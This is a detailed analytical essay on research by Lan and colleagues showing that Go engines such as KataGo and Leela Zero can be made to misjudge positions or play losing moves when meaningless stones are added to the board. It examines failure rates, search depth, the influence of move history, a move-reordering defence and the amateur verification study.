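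These figures are for networks without search. The method saved much less computation when the target was a full engine. With KataGo at 50 simulations per move, the program ran the examiner 42,974 times and the target 76,426 times when searching for value failures, and 41,702 and 89,512 times when searching for policy failures. The examiner ran about half as often as the target, whereas for KataGo's network at a threshold of 0.7 it ran less than once per hundred target evaluations. Lan and colleagues don't explain the difference. If each run of the target counts as 50 network evaluations, the same formula gives a speed-up of less than two. They say they tested only one engine with search, KataGo, on a single set of 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games, because the target is much slower when it searches.

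## How often networks without search fail

Lan and colleagues ran most of their tests on networks without search, which are weaker than the full engines but still play well. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a later 40-block KataGo network plays at the level of a top-100 European professional without search, and at a superhuman level with 4,096 simulations per move.

### Four engines and 99 games

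All four engines follow the method of AlphaGo Zero and learn by playing against themselves. Facebook trained ELF OpenGo on about 2,000 graphics processors to reproduce DeepMind's results. Leela Zero, a crowd-sourced project, trained for several years. KataGo, which Wu developed with computing resources from Jane Street, became stronger than ELF OpenGo after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics processors.

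For CGI, Lan and colleagues cite *Accelerating and Improving AlphaZero Using Population Based Training* (Wu, Wei and Wu, 2020). Neither Wu is the developer of KataGo, but both also worked on the study of added stones. Wu, Wei and Wu trained 16 networks side by side, and each network learned from the games of all 16. After every round, the networks played a tournament, and copies of the three strongest replaced the three weakest. The program then raised or lowered two of each copy's training settings by 20%. One of these settings is the weight given to value errors relative to policy errors.

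The best network trained with this method won up to 74% of its games against ELF OpenGo, while one trained without it had levelled off at 47%. Lan and colleagues rank KataGo far above Leela Zero, Leela Zero above ELF OpenGo, and ELF OpenGo level with CGI. The equal ranking of ELF OpenGo and CGI fits the 47% win rate better than the 74%, but they don't specify which CGI network they used.

These networks are no longer current. According to KataGo's update log, the project switched its self-play games to a 60-block network in January 2022, then moved through several newer designs, and began switching to transformers in August 2026. The older KataGo networks are convolutional, so each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. A transformer can relate distant points directly, so its failure rates may be higher or lower than the 2022 rates.

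The 99 games come from five sources:

- 19 games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself during training;
- 20 games between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, an earlier DeepMind program;
- 20 games between AlphaGo Master and human champions;
- 20 games from the finals of the LG Cup between 2001 and 2020;
- 20 games from the finals of the Asian TV Cup in the same years, where players have much less time to think.

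The first set is one game short because its first game was between two players moving at random. Lan and colleagues later added a sixth set of randomly selected amateur games from Fox, an online Go server. The results by engine cover only the original 99 games.

### Failures per game

The table gives the percentage of games in which the search found at least one failure. The number before the slash is for the one-stone test and the number after it is for the two-stone test. The second number includes the games counted in the first.

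| Engine | Value, 0.5 | Value, 0.7 | Policy, 0.5 | Policy, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 99 / 100 | 86 / 94 | 70 / 92 | 55 / 82 |
| Leela Zero | 90 / 98 | 70 / 84 | 92 / 97 | 75 / 93 |
| ELF OpenGo | 92 / 100 | 65 / 87 | 93 / 97 | 77 / 88 |
| CGI | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 87 / 96 | 75 / 89 |

With up to two added stones, the search found a value failure at the 0.5 threshold in every game for three of the four engines, and in 98% of games for Leela Zero. Raising the threshold to 0.7 lowered most rates, but no two-stone rate fell below 82%.

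Lan and colleagues also tested KataGo's network with a threshold of 0.9 and found value failures in 62% of games and policy failures in 48%. At this threshold, a value failure means the network puts a player's chance of winning at 10% or less where the examiner puts it at 90% or more, or the reverse. A policy failure means the network's move turns an almost certain win into an almost certain loss.

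### Failures per altered board

A success rate of 92% does not mean that the network blunders on 92% of altered boards. It means that in 92% of games, a search that could try hundreds of thousands of boards found at least one blunder. A search like this can turn a very rare error into a high success rate. If each of N boards has the same independent probability p of causing a failure, the chance that a game contains at least one is

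1 − (1 − p)^N

An average game yields about 600,000 altered boards. A network that failed on one board in 600,000 would fail at least once in about 63% of games, and a network that failed on one in 200,000 would fail at least once in about 95%.

Lan and colleagues don't report how often the networks fail per board, but their figures allow a rough estimate. In the search for policy failures by KataGo's network at a threshold of 0.5, the target evaluated an average of 128,228 boards per game, and 92% of the searches succeeded. That is 0.92 failures per 128,228 boards, or about one in 139,000. If every board were equally likely to cause a failure, this would be the standard estimate of that probability, as long as the average includes the searches that found nothing. The same calculation for the other two-stone results gives the number of boards per failure:

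| Engine | Value, 0.5 | Value, 0.7 | Policy, 0.5 | Policy, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 6,200 | 47,000 | 139,000 | 283,000 |
| Leela Zero | 38,000 | 114,000 | 18,000 | 39,000 |
| ELF OpenGo | 11,000 | 49,000 | 17,000 | 36,000 |
| CGI | 40 | 45 | 17,000 | 28,000 |

Engines with similar per-game failure rates in the first table can differ widely per board. KataGo and Leela Zero have policy failures at 0.5 in 92% and 97% of games, but KataGo's are about eight times rarer per board. All the engines except Leela Zero have value failures at 0.5 in 100% of games, but CGI's network fails on about one board in 40 and KataGo's on about one in 6,000. A typical position allows about 90 ways to add a single meaningless stone, so with CGI the search usually found a failure at one of the first positions it tried. CGI's estimate is also sensitive to small details, such as whether the count includes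 the target's evaluations of the original boards.

The estimates are rough, partly because the search works backwards and so most of the boards it tried come from late in the game. Late positions have more secure territory where a meaningless stone can go, but they often have little left to fight over, and a move can lose half of the winning chances only if something large is at stake. The same network might fail more or less often on boards made from the fiftieth move of a game.

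The estimates also leave out the positions that the program skipped, such as those that the target already got wrong.

Dividing total failures by total boards searched makes failures look rarer than they are when games vary in difficulty. Suppose that a failure occurs on one board in 100 in one game and on one board in 100,000 in another. To find one failure in each, the search would need about 100 boards in the first game and 100,000 in the second. That is two failures in 100,100 boards, or about one in 50,000, but the average of the two games' rates is about one in 200. The first figure is so low because nearly all the boards searched come from the difficult game.

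Failures probably also come in clusters. If a white stone at a certain point confuses the network by itself, it may still do so when paired with most of the 45 or so black stones the program could add. The search stops at the first of these boards and doesn't count the others, which would also make the estimate too low.

The results for KataGo's policy are consistent with this. With one failure per 139,000 boards and 600,000 boards per game, the formula predicts at least one failure in almost 99% of games, but the search for failures found one in 92%. Failures may cluster in some games, which would leave more games without any. The formula also doesn't account for the lost positions that the search skips. With half as many boards, it would predict 88%.

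### Do stronger engines fail less often?

Lan and colleagues found that the engines ranked in the same order for robustness to policy failures as for playing strength. KataGo was far ahead, followed by Leela Zero, with ELF OpenGo and CGI about level. For value failures, Leela Zero was the most robust, followed by ELF OpenGo, KataGo and CGI. The researchers ranked the engines partly by how many boards the search for failures had to try, because many of its success rates were close to 100%.

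The match between playing strength and policy robustness depends almost entirely on KataGo. At a threshold of 0.5, the other three engines each have one policy failure per 17,000 or 18,000 boards, which is too close to rank them. At 0.7, finding a failure in Leela Zero takes more boards than in ELF OpenGo or CGI, but Leela Zero also has the highest success rate of the three. Even a perfect match would be weak evidence with only four engines. If two were tied for last place, a random ranking of all four would be correct one time in 12.

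The finding for value failures is harder to dismiss. KataGo is much stronger than Leela Zero, yet it had value failures on more than twice as many boards at 0.7 and about six times as many at 0.5.

One possible reason is that the value network has less to learn from. Wu points out that each game in AlphaZero's training gives the value only one noisy result, a win or a loss, while the policy gets many samples. If a player loses because of one misjudged corner, the result doesn't show which part of the board was responsible. The value network might therefore rely on features that usually go along with winning but don't cause it, and added stones could disturb those features.

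But KataGo's network was trained to predict the owner of each point, which was meant to reduce this problem by giving the network direct feedback on which area it misjudged. Wu believed KataGo was the first program to do this in self-play training for Go. If this feedback protected a network from irrelevant stones, KataGo should have had fewer value failures than Leela Zero. The engines differ in many other ways, though, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of this feature.

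Another reason might be that a wrong value does not always lead to a bad move. When an engine searches, it compares the values of the positions that different moves lead to. If an irrelevant stone lowers all of these values by 0.5, the best move still has the highest value. An engine could therefore win most of its games with a value network that is badly wrong on altered boards, as long as the error is similar for every move. Policy errors do more direct harm, because a network without search plays the move with the highest probability.

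CGI's value network failed on about one altered board in 40, although the engine was about as strong as ELF OpenGo. In an ordinary game, players have little reason to waste moves inside secure territory, so such boards would rarely arise. Wu, Wei and Wu had hoped that competition among their 16 networks would help expose their weaknesses, but if Lan and colleagues tested one of those networks, the competition did not remove this weakness. The changing weight on value errors during training might also have affected the result. In tests on a smaller board, networks trained with a weight of 2 were generally stronger than those trained with 0.5, but the tests did not measure robustness.

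Lan and colleagues also conclude that policy failures are generally harder to find than value failures, but this reflects the results for two of the engines, KataGo and CGI. KataGo's policy failures are 23 times rarer per board than its value failures at a threshold of 0.5 and six times rarer at 0.7, and the gap for CGI is even larger. Leela Zero's policy failures are two to three times more common than its value failures, and ELF OpenGo's are somewhat more common at 0.7.

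### Games by different players

The next table compares the game sources at a threshold of 0.7, averaged over the four engines. The percentages are again for the one-stone and two-stone tests. The columns next to them give the average number of boards the target evaluated per game.

| Games | Value failures | Boards tried | Policy failures | Boards tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero against itself | 78 / 89 | 14,691 | 57 / 82 | 33,314 |
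| AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master | 90 / 95 | 12,977 | 84 / 94 | 13,374 |
| AlphaGo Master and champions | 60 / 81 | 173,844 | 51 / 80 | 227,202 |
| LG Cup | 85 / 95 | 12,650 | 84 / 96 | 52,055 |
| Asian TV Cup | 88 / 95 | 14,988 | 75 / 88 | 79,688 |
| Fox amateurs | 83 / 94 | 53,792 | 75 / 87 | 141,120 |

With two added stones, the search succeeded in at least 80% of games from every source. Lan and colleagues had included the Fox games to check whether games by weaker players, which are easier for people to understand, are also harder to attack. They do not seem to be, since the success rates are close to those for the Asian TV Cup. But the search had to try three to four times as many boards in the amateur games to find value failures, and almost twice as many to find policy failures. Failures thus seem to be rarer in amateur games, though not rare enough to change the success rate much.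 They can still be severe. In one published example, from a game at the modest amateur rank of 12 kyu, KataGo's network made a policy failure at the 0.9 threshold.

Attacks succeeded least often on the games between AlphaGo Master and human champions, and required by far the most boards. KataGo's failure rates on these games can be calculated from its averages. Its policy failure rate at 0.7 averaged 82% over the five original sets and was 89%, 100%, 80% and 85% on the other four, so its rate on the Master games was about 55%, or 11 of the 20 games. The same calculation for value failures gives about 80%.

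AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its games against the champions. Lan and colleagues suggest that when one player is much stronger than the other, the winner may become so obvious that the network easily judges the position. One bad move is also less likely to lose such a game. If Black is 40 points ahead and fails to kill a white group worth 30 points, Black still wins by 10, so the mistake barely lowers Black's chance of winning and does not count as a policy failure.

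Lan and colleagues played two versions of KataGo against each other. The stronger player used the 40-block network with 800 simulations per move. The weaker player used the 20-block network, which is much weaker even with the same number of simulations. They varied the weaker player's simulations from 5 to 1,600 per move, generated 20 games for each setting, and checked the games for failures by KataGo's network without search, at a threshold of 0.7.

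When the weaker player had only 5 simulations, both kinds of failure were hard to find, and the one-stone test found no policy failures in 20 games. The success rates rose as the weaker player got more simulations and the gap in strength narrowed. This supports the explanation, because the stronger player's settings stayed the same throughout. With only 20 games per setting, however, each game changes the measured rate by five percentage points, and the true success rate could be as high as about 14% even when the test found no failures.

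The experiment doesn't show whether failures became rarer because the winner was obvious or because the lead was too large to lose in one move. Lan and colleagues could have separated these effects by grouping positions according to the margin on the board. Something besides a difference in strength also affects the failure rate. AlphaGo Zero's games against itself were between equal players, yet policy failures appeared in only 57% of them in the one-stone test, close to the 51% for AlphaGo Master's games against champions and well below the 84% for the LG Cup.

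### Without the territory rule

Lan and colleagues repeated the tests of KataGo's network without the rule that added stones must lie in one player's territory, at a threshold of 0.7, on four of the five original sets (all except the games between AlphaGo Master and champions). The table gives the success rates averaged over the four sets:

| Test | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
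| Value failures, one stone | 89% | 94% |
| Value failures, two stones | 98% | 98% |
| Policy failures, one stone | 62% | 78% |
| Policy failures, two stones | 89% | 100% |

Removing the rule made the largest difference to policy failures. The two-stone test then found one in every game, whereas with the rule it had found them in 80% of the LG Cup games. A stone outside secure territory is closer to the fighting, so it may be more likely to draw the network's attention to the wrong place. It is also more likely to change the position in a way the examiner overlooks, so some of the extra failures might be the examiner's mistakes.

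For value failures, the two-stone success rates were the same in all four sets with and without the rule, but the rates per board differed. The target evaluated an average of about 46,000 boards per game before the search ended without the rule, and about 18,000 with it. The extra boards therefore contained proportionally fewer value failures, and stones in secure territory seem to mislead KataGo's value more often than stones elsewhere. The rates for policy failures were closer, at about one per 133,000 boards without the rule and one per 172,000 with it, and in the Asian TV Cup games policy failures were more frequent with the rule.

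## What more search and the record of recent moves change

A full engine can recover from a wrong policy only if its search tries the right move and explores it far enough to reveal its outcome. One formula largely determines whether this happens within 50 simulations.

### How the search divides its simulations

At each position on its way down the tree, KataGo picks the move with the highest score under a formula called PUCT. In Wu's version, the score is

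V + 1.1 × P × √N / (1 + n)

V is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move so far, and P is the move's policy probability. n is the number of simulations through that move, and N is the number through all moves at that position. V runs roughly from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so a winning chance of 0.9 corresponds to a V of 0.8. The rest of the formula is the bonus, which grows slowly while simulations go to other moves.

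Suppose that in the opening example the policy gives the losing move, E11, a probability of 99.9% and the killing move, E1, the remaining 0.1%. Suppose also that V is the same for both, so only the bonus matters, and that every simulation so far has gone to E11.

| Simulations so far | Bonus for E11 | Bonus for E1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.152 | 0.008 |
| 400 | 0.055 | 0.022 |
| 1,000 | 0.0347 | 0.0348 |

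After 50 simulations, E11's bonus is still about twenty times as large as E1's. The search first simulates E1 only after about 1,000 simulations. If the policy had given E1 a probability of 1%, the search would have first simulated it after about 100.

The real search would take longer to try E1 than this, because an untried move has no average result and the program has to assign one. Wu's version takes the average for the current position and subtracts up to 0.2, depending on how much of the policy's probability is on moves already searched. With that deduction, the search would first try E1 after about 35,000 simulations. During full training searches, Wu dropped the deduction at the root and mixed random noise into the policy there, which helps the search find unexpected moves.

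E1 gains little if E11 turns out badly. E1's starting value is based on the average of the simulations so far, and nearly all of them have gone through E11, so that average falls along with E11's. A later KataGo update makes the search more willing to try new moves when the ones it has tried turn out worse than expected, according to the release notes *New Neural Net Architecture!*.

Suppose E1 does get a simulation and the network then gives Black a 90% chance of winning, so E1's V is 0.8. If E11's V is −0.2, no bonus in the table is nearly large enough to close the gap, and almost every later simulation goes to E1. But E11 already has 1,000 simulations, so an engine that plays the most-searched move would need about 1,000 more to switch to E1. By default, KataGo can choose a move with fewer simulations than the leader if a cautious estimate of the move's value is better and it has at least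 15% as many simulations. E1 would then need about 150.

The first simulation of a move can also mislead the search. Wu noticed in informal tests that the network sometimes gave a good but unexpected move a poor value at first, and the search then abandoned it. During training, he therefore forced the search to return to such moves a minimum number of times. If the added stones distort the network's value as well as its policy, an ordinary search could abandon E1 in the same way.

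### From one simulation to fifty

Lan and colleagues tested KataGo with 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 simulations on the 19 games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself, at a threshold of 0.5. One simulation is the same as using the network alone. The table gives the percentage of games with at least one failure, for the one-stone and two-stone tests, and the average number of boards the target evaluated per game.

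| Simulations | Value failures | Boards tried | Policy failures | Boards tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 / 100 | 1,016 | 84 / 100 | 18,347 |
| 5 | 89 / 95 | 4,454 | 100 / 100 | 3,309 |
| 10 | 89 / 95 | 6,501 | 95 / 100 | 6,666 |
| 25 | 84 / 89 | 18,516 | 79 / 100 | 12,466 |
| 50 | 53 / 58 | 76,426 | 21 / 68 | 89,512 |

The largest change comes between 25 and 50 simulations. Policy failures in the one-stone test fall from 79% of games to 21%, and value failures in the two-stone test fall from 89% to 58%. With two stones, the program could make KataGo play a losing move in every game at 25 simulations and still in 68% of games at 50.

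Policy failures became steadily harder to find with more simulations, even where the rate stayed at 100%. When simulations rose from 5 to 25, the program had to try almost four times as many boards to find a failure, although it always found one. From 25 to 50, the number of boards rose another sevenfold, and the program found no failure in six of the 19 games.

A very small search was worse than no search. When the engine used five simulations, the attacking program found a policy failure in every game by adding a single stone, compared with 84% of games against the network alone. It also needed less than a fifth as many boards. Lan and colleagues conclude that a small search can't recover from bad network outputs, but they don't explain why it should do worse than the network alone. One likely reason is that a five-simulation search chooses its move from only a handful of values. In these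 games, the network's value failed on about one altered board in 1,000 and its policy on about one in 18,000. A few simulations may therefore replace the policy's sound first choice with a move whose value is wrong. With more simulations, the engine averages over more positions, so one wrong value has less effect.

Dividing by the share of successful searches gives a rough failure rate per board. At 50 simulations, each kind of failure occurs on about one board in 130,000. Compared with the network alone, search makes value failures about 130 times rarer and policy failures about seven times rarer.

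These estimates may still be too high for 50 simulations. In the eight games without a value failure, the program should have searched every altered board, an average of 600,000 per game. But it averaged only 76,426 boards over all 19 games, so those eight can have averaged at most about 180,000. Either these games had unusually few altered boards, or the averages leave out searches that found nothing, or the program stopped early. In the last two cases, failures would be rarer than estimated.

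### The 58% in the abstract

According to the abstract, two added stones can make KataGo with 50 simulations play a losing move in 58% of the AlphaGo Zero games. The paper's table gives 58% for value failures and 68% for losing moves. The introduction gives success rates of "over 58%" against engines with 50 simulations, which roughly fits both figures, so the abstract may have attached the lower one to the wrong kind of failure. If the table is right, the abstract understates how often the program found a losing move.

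The rates of 58% and 68% differ by two games, 11 and 13 out of 19. If these were a random sample of similar games, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 36% to 77% for the first rate and about 46% to 85% for the second, so the two figures are compatible with the same underlying rate. In the one-stone test, the drop from 15 games to 4 between 25 and 50 simulations is too large to be due to the small sample.

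The sample is also narrow in a way that the intervals don't capture, since all 19 games come from one program's training.

### Fifty simulations against the searches people use

Fifty simulations is far below what users of these engines normally allow. KataGo's example settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*, limits the search to 500 visits per move. Wu's test matches against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo used 1,600. KataGo's release notes mention work to shorten the delay between moves for people who run hundreds of thousands or millions of simulations. In one of Wu's matches, ELF OpenGo ran 16,000 simulations in 9 seconds on one graphics processor, so 50 would take about 0.03 seconds at that speed.

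KataGo's "visits" include search left over from earlier turns. If it examined 200 positions on its last turn and 50 of them are still relevant after the opponent's reply, a limit of 200 visits allows 150 new ones. In a real game, KataGo might have found E1 while searching an earlier move, and it would keep that part of the tree. An altered board has no earlier turns, so the search starts with no saved visits.

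Lan and colleagues seem mistaken to defend the small search by comparing it with MuZero, because DeepMind trained and tested MuZero with 800 simulations per move for board games and used 50 for Atari video games. A better argument for the small search is that a later KataGo network plays like a strong European professional without any search, so KataGo with 50 simulations may well be superhuman on ordinary boards. Its failures at this setting would then be interesting as real failures of a very strong player, but they wouldn't be representative of KataGo at 500 or 1,600 simulations.

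Failures also occur above 50 simulations. In one published example, an engine with 100 simulations chooses a losing move after two stones are added, but Lan and colleagues give no failure rate for that setting, so extending the trend would be guesswork. Between 25 and 50 simulations, policy failures became about ten times rarer per board, and another drop of that size would leave fewer than one per game. But failures fell much more slowly at lower simulation counts, and the policy might occasionally be so confident in the wrong move that even a long search neglects the right one. Opponents trained to beat KataGo have done so despite large searches, so strength in ordinary games doesn't guarantee that an engine will avoid blunders.

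Testing larger searches would have taken much more computation, though perhaps less than it seems. In the search for policy failures at 50 simulations, the examiner used about 33 million network evaluations per game and the target about 4.5 million. Raising the target to 800 simulations on the same number of boards would have nearly tripled the total. The larger increase would come from failures becoming rarer, because the program would have to search more boards to find one.

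A target with 800 simulations would also be as strong as the examiner. The only difference would be the hint, which makes the examiner consider the best move from the original board. With more than 800, the target would search more deeply than the examiner. A convincing test at 800 simulations or more would need an examiner with a much longer search.

More recent work doesn't show how well KataGo handles added stones. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compares the program with perfect play at different amounts of search, but on endgame puzzles. AI Sensei, a company that analyses Go games for its users, reports in its announcement *Transformers are here* that KataGo's newest networks give "significantly stronger analysis" with the same number of simulations. Even if the company is right, that improvement might or might not extend to positions with added stones.

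### The added stones are also the latest moves

Lan and colleagues append the two stones to the game record as moves, so the network receives them both as stones on the board and as the most recent moves.

KataGo's network receives the five most recent moves. In the opening example, the latest two become B19 and P1, both far from the white group in danger. The real last moves shift back two places, and the oldest two drop out. The one-stone test instead adds a pass to the record. The network has separate inputs that mark which of the five moves were passes, and a pass in the middle of a game is at least as odd as a wasted stone.

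After examining the failures they had found, Lan and colleagues concluded that policy failures often occur because the engines rely too heavily on the last move. In the opening example, White's last real move was E3, two points above E1. If KataGo's network receives E3 as the last move, with both added stones still on the board, it chooses E1 without any search. The blunder therefore requires both the extra stones and a record in which they have just been played.

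In a 2025 forum thread started by Hoffmann, *Trying to understand AlphaZero and LC0*, another poster quotes Wu's explanation of why recent moves should matter to a Go network. The training games come from an engine that searches, and the search is much stronger than the network alone. The latest moves are therefore evidence of what a strong player judged best, and the network can make better predictions by treating the play so far as good.

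He illustrates this with a hallway that has a lever at each end, one good and one bad. A network that can't distinguish the levers has no basis for favoring left or right. But if its input shows that a strong search has just walked left, that is good evidence for continuing left. Continuing also saves simulations that the search would otherwise waste on walking back and forth.

The assumption fails whenever a search explores a line that contains a blunder, but Wu argues that this does little harm, because the engine won't choose that line and the winning side only has to play well enough to show that the line is bad. Accuracy matters most along the line of best play, where the assumption holds.

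Added stones break the assumption in the position where the engine has to choose its move, which is where accuracy matters most. In the opening example, Wu's reasoning suggests why E1 gets such a low probability. On the altered board, Black has apparently played B19 instead of killing the white group, and White has then played P1 instead of saving it. If both were strong players, the fate of that group can't matter much. This would be a sensible inference for a network trained on good play, and it is wrong only because neither move was a real choice. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it is consistent with E3 restoring the right move.

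In a 2018 discussion titled *How Leela uses history planes*, Tristrom Cooke similarly proposed that Leela Chess Zero uses the previous moves to identify which squares have just gained support, then raises the probability of moves to those squares.

This also explains why search can help so much once it reaches the right move. After Black plays E1 in the search tree, E1 is the latest move in the record and the added stones are second and third. After five moves, the added stones are no longer in the record. The record is most misleading at the root, where the policy determines whether E1 gets a simulation.

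### Averaging over two orders of moves

Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, and Lan and colleagues used this to build a simple defence. The program takes an earlier pair from the last few moves and puts it at the end, so that different moves appear to be the latest. If the reordered game is legal, the program runs the network on both versions and averages the two policies.

The paper's formula for the new order can't be right as printed. It repeats two moves whose points are already occupied, and it has one player move twice in a row. The idea is still clear. If a game ends with real moves A and B followed by added stones C and D, the reordered version ends with C, D, A, B. The colours still alternate, and the latest moves the network receives are now real ones.

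Lan and colleagues applied this to KataGo's network without search, on the same 19 games and at the same threshold of 0.5:

| KataGo | One stone | Two stones |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 84% | 100% |
| Network, averaged over two orders | 58% | 89% |
| 25 simulations | 79% | 100% |
| 50 simulations | 21% | 68% |

Averaging protected KataGo better than a search with 25 simulations and required one extra network evaluation. Policy failures still remained in 11 of the 19 games with one stone and in 17 with two. Lan and colleagues don't report a search that starts from the averaged policy. Combining them might work well, since a search mostly needs the policy to give the right move a reasonable probability.

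The 58% and 89% of failures that survive the defence can include some caused by the move history, not the board itself, because the average still gives half its weight to the misleading order. For example, the policy might give E1 2% and E11 70% in the original order, and 60% and 10% in the reordered game. The network gets the move right when the history is sensible, but the averages are 31% for E1 and 40% for E11, so the program still plays E11. The added stones also stay among the last five moves after the reordering, just further back.

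The improvement could also overstate the role of history. Averaging two outputs of any network tends to cancel some of its errors, even if the two inputs differ in a way unrelated to recent moves. A fair control would average over two orientations of the board and keep the order of moves unchanged. KataGo has a setting that averages the network's output at the root over several rotations and reflections, but by default it uses only one.

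Lan and colleagues didn't apply the defence to value failures, so it is unclear how far those depend on history. Wu's explanation covers both the policy and value outputs, because a network that assumes good play should also adjust its estimate of who is winning. But in KataGo's network, value failures were much more common than policy failures, and the two may have different causes.

### KataGo can ignore the history

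KataGo's example settings file includes an option that limits the influence of "bad or bogus move sequences" played before the current position. The option is on by default when KataGo analyses a game for a user, but the matching option for when KataGo plays is off by default. The file suggests turning it on if KataGo has to play from positions reached by moves it did not choose, which include boards altered by meaningless stones.

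The option applies only to moves made before the root. Moves tried during the search still count as recent moves for the positions that follow them, and according to Wu, this is where recent moves are useful.

The same engine can therefore treat the same altered board differently in analysis and in play. If someone adds B19 and P1 to a game record and analyzes it with the default settings, the evaluation should give little or no weight to the two strange moves. In play, the default settings let those moves fully influence the policy. Analysis also adds some noise at the root by default, which spreads simulations over more moves and gives E1 a better chance of being tried. Lan and colleagues don't specify which of these options their tests used, but they describe an altered position as a list of moves. That description and the effect of E3 in the opening example suggest that the network received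 the move history.

Users can also leave out the history by entering a position as a set of stones with no moves. KataGo's *Analysis Engine* documentation recommends giving the real moves when they are known, both to handle ko correctly and because the network may use the history in its predictions. This advice makes sense for real games, where the moves carry information.

Changing the recorded history of an altered board is a simple way to separate the effect of the history from the effect of the added stones. For every failure they found, Lan and colleagues could have run the same target on the altered board three times: with the added stones as the latest moves, with the original game's last moves as the latest, and with no history. A failure that occurs only in the first run would come from the history, while one that occurs in all three would come from the stones on the board. They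 did something close to the second run for the opening example, but they don't report it for the other failures.

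## Whether weaker players can confirm the mistakes

All the failures counted so far depend on the examiner's judgement, which could be wrong, so Lan and colleagues had much weaker judges check a sample. If such a judge can see that a move loses, the claim no longer depends on the examiner alone. A move may still be a blunder when the judge can't tell, but then only the examiner's rating supports the claim.

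### Three amateurs and 100 examples

Lan and colleagues picked 100 examples at random from all their experiments and showed them to three amateur players, ranked 2 kyu, 3 dan and 5 dan. Go beginners start at around 30 kyu and count down to 1 kyu as they improve, and amateur ranks then go from 1 dan up to 7 dan. Each rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player gets at the start to make the game even. The 2-kyu player was six ranks below the 5-dan player and would need about six handicap stones for an even game against them.

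Both versions of the paper describe the mistakes as obvious even to beginners. The study can't support that, because even its weakest judge was near the top of the kyu ranks.

To test whether the added stones were meaningless, Lan and colleagues showed the judges the original board and the stones. The judges quickly agreed that the stones were meaningless in 90% of the examples. They also accepted the other 10% after thinking longer and discussing them with each other.

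To test the losing moves, Lan and colleagues showed the judges both boards and the engine's move on each, so the original move served as a hint. The judges recognised 100% of the new moves as turning a win into a loss when the target was a network without search, but only 70% when it was an engine with search. Lan and colleagues explain that an engine that looks ahead tends to avoid clearly bad moves, so its remaining errors are subtler.

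The test of losing moves covers only policy failures. For value failures, the judges' acceptance of the added stones is already useful evidence of a mistake, but it doesn't show which of the target's two values is wrong.

Two of the published examples were hard for people to verify. In one, White is to move and should save a threatened group. After two meaningless stones are added, an engine using 100 simulations plays elsewhere and the group dies. Even when given the right move as a hint, people found it hard to confirm that the engine's move was bad, because they had to work out that nothing could save the group afterwards. Verifying the opening example doesn't require this calculation.

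The other is the white stone at J3 mentioned earlier, which can capture a black stone at J2. The judges could see that White gains something from it, so to accept it as meaningless they had to count both players' territory and find that the gain was too small to change the winner. Most players would probably call such a stone small rather than meaningless.

### The abstract's 90%

According to the abstract, amateurs found that 90% of the examples lead the engine to play "an obviously inferior action". In the body of the paper, however, 90% is the share of examples whose added stones the judges quickly accepted as meaningless, and the figures for inferior moves are 100% and 70%. Both versions of the paper contain this discrepancy.

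The abstract may attach the 90% figure to the wrong question, as it seems to do with the 58%. Or the 90% may be an average. If two-thirds of the losing moves came from networks without search and one-third from engines with search, the judges would have recognised 90% of them overall. But Lan and colleagues don't report how many of each kind the judges saw.

A random sample of the published results would have contained far fewer losing moves by engines with search. The success rates imply that the main Go tests found about 1,760 failures, of which about 70 (4%) were losing moves by KataGo with 5 to 50 simulations. A random sample of 100 would therefore include about four. But the judges recognised exactly 70% of such moves in their sample, which requires at least ten. Either the sample was not a simple random draw, or it came from a larger set of experiments than the tables cover. The example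 with 100 simulations suggests a larger set, since the tables don't include that setting.

The 70% is also imprecise if it means seven out of ten examples, because the 95% confidence interval would then run from about 40% to 89%.

This affects one of the paper's main claims, that in at least 58% of the selected games there are positions where ordinary people can do better than the strongest engines. With 50 simulations, KataGo played a losing move in 68% of the games. If people could confirm 70% of those moves as mistakes, about 48% of the games would have a confirmed blunder. The true share could be lower, because the 70% may include engines with shorter searches, whose mistakes are probably easier to see. It could also be higher, because the program stopped at the first failure in each game and may have missed a more obvious one.

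### What the study didn't control for

According to the examiner, the original move was good and the new one was bad in every pair the judges saw. A judge who realised this could have scored 100% by always rejecting the new move, without looking at the board. There is no sign that the judges did this, and they failed to confirm 30% of the moves by engines with search, which suggests they weren't simply agreeing. But the 100% result doesn't show how well they could tell a blunder from a harmless change of move.

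Lan and colleagues could have tested this with control pairs, in which the engine changes its move after the stones are added but the new move is just as good. They don't report using any. Suppose the judges had seen 50 blunders and 50 controls in random order and rejected all 50 blunders. If they had also rejected 20 of the controls, only 71% of their rejections would have been correct, compared with 96% if they had rejected two.

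The test of the added stones had the same weakness. The examiner had rated every stone meaningless, and the judges ended up agreeing every time. Lan and colleagues could have included stones that matter, such as a black stone that fills one of its own group's two eyes, to find out whether the judges would notice them.

The hint also limits how well the study supports Lan and colleagues' conclusion that engines far stronger than people can still make simple mistakes that people would not. It is easier to see that E1 is better than E11 when someone points out both moves than to find E1 on a full board, and the engine had no such help. A 2-kyu player might miss E1 on both boards. To test whether people would avoid the mistake, Lan and colleagues would have had to show them only the altered board and ask for a move. The hint is reasonable for the narrower question of whether the engine's move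 is a blunder, since the engine found the better move itself on the original board.

Three judges are also too few to show how the ability to confirm a mistake depends on playing strength. Lan and colleagues don't report each judge's answers separately or explain how they counted disagreements. The judges discussed the examples, so the 5-dan player may have persuaded the other two. If each judge had answered alone, the results would have shown whether the 2-kyu player could confirm as many examples as the 5-dan player.

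### NoGo, with a program as the verifier

Lan and colleagues also tried their method on NoGo, a variant of Go. Burke, Davies and Tennenhouse give its rules in *Winning and losing NoGo is PSPACE-complete* (2026). Players take turns placing a stone on an empty point, and a move is legal only if every group on the board, of either colour, has at least one liberty afterwards. Captures are therefore illegal, and so is filling the last liberty of one's own group. Players may not pass, and a player who has no legal move loses.

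Since there is no score, players try to keep points where only they can move. For example, if a black group has two one-point eyes and no other liberties, White can't play in either. Black can fill one but not the other, so the group gives Black one spare move.

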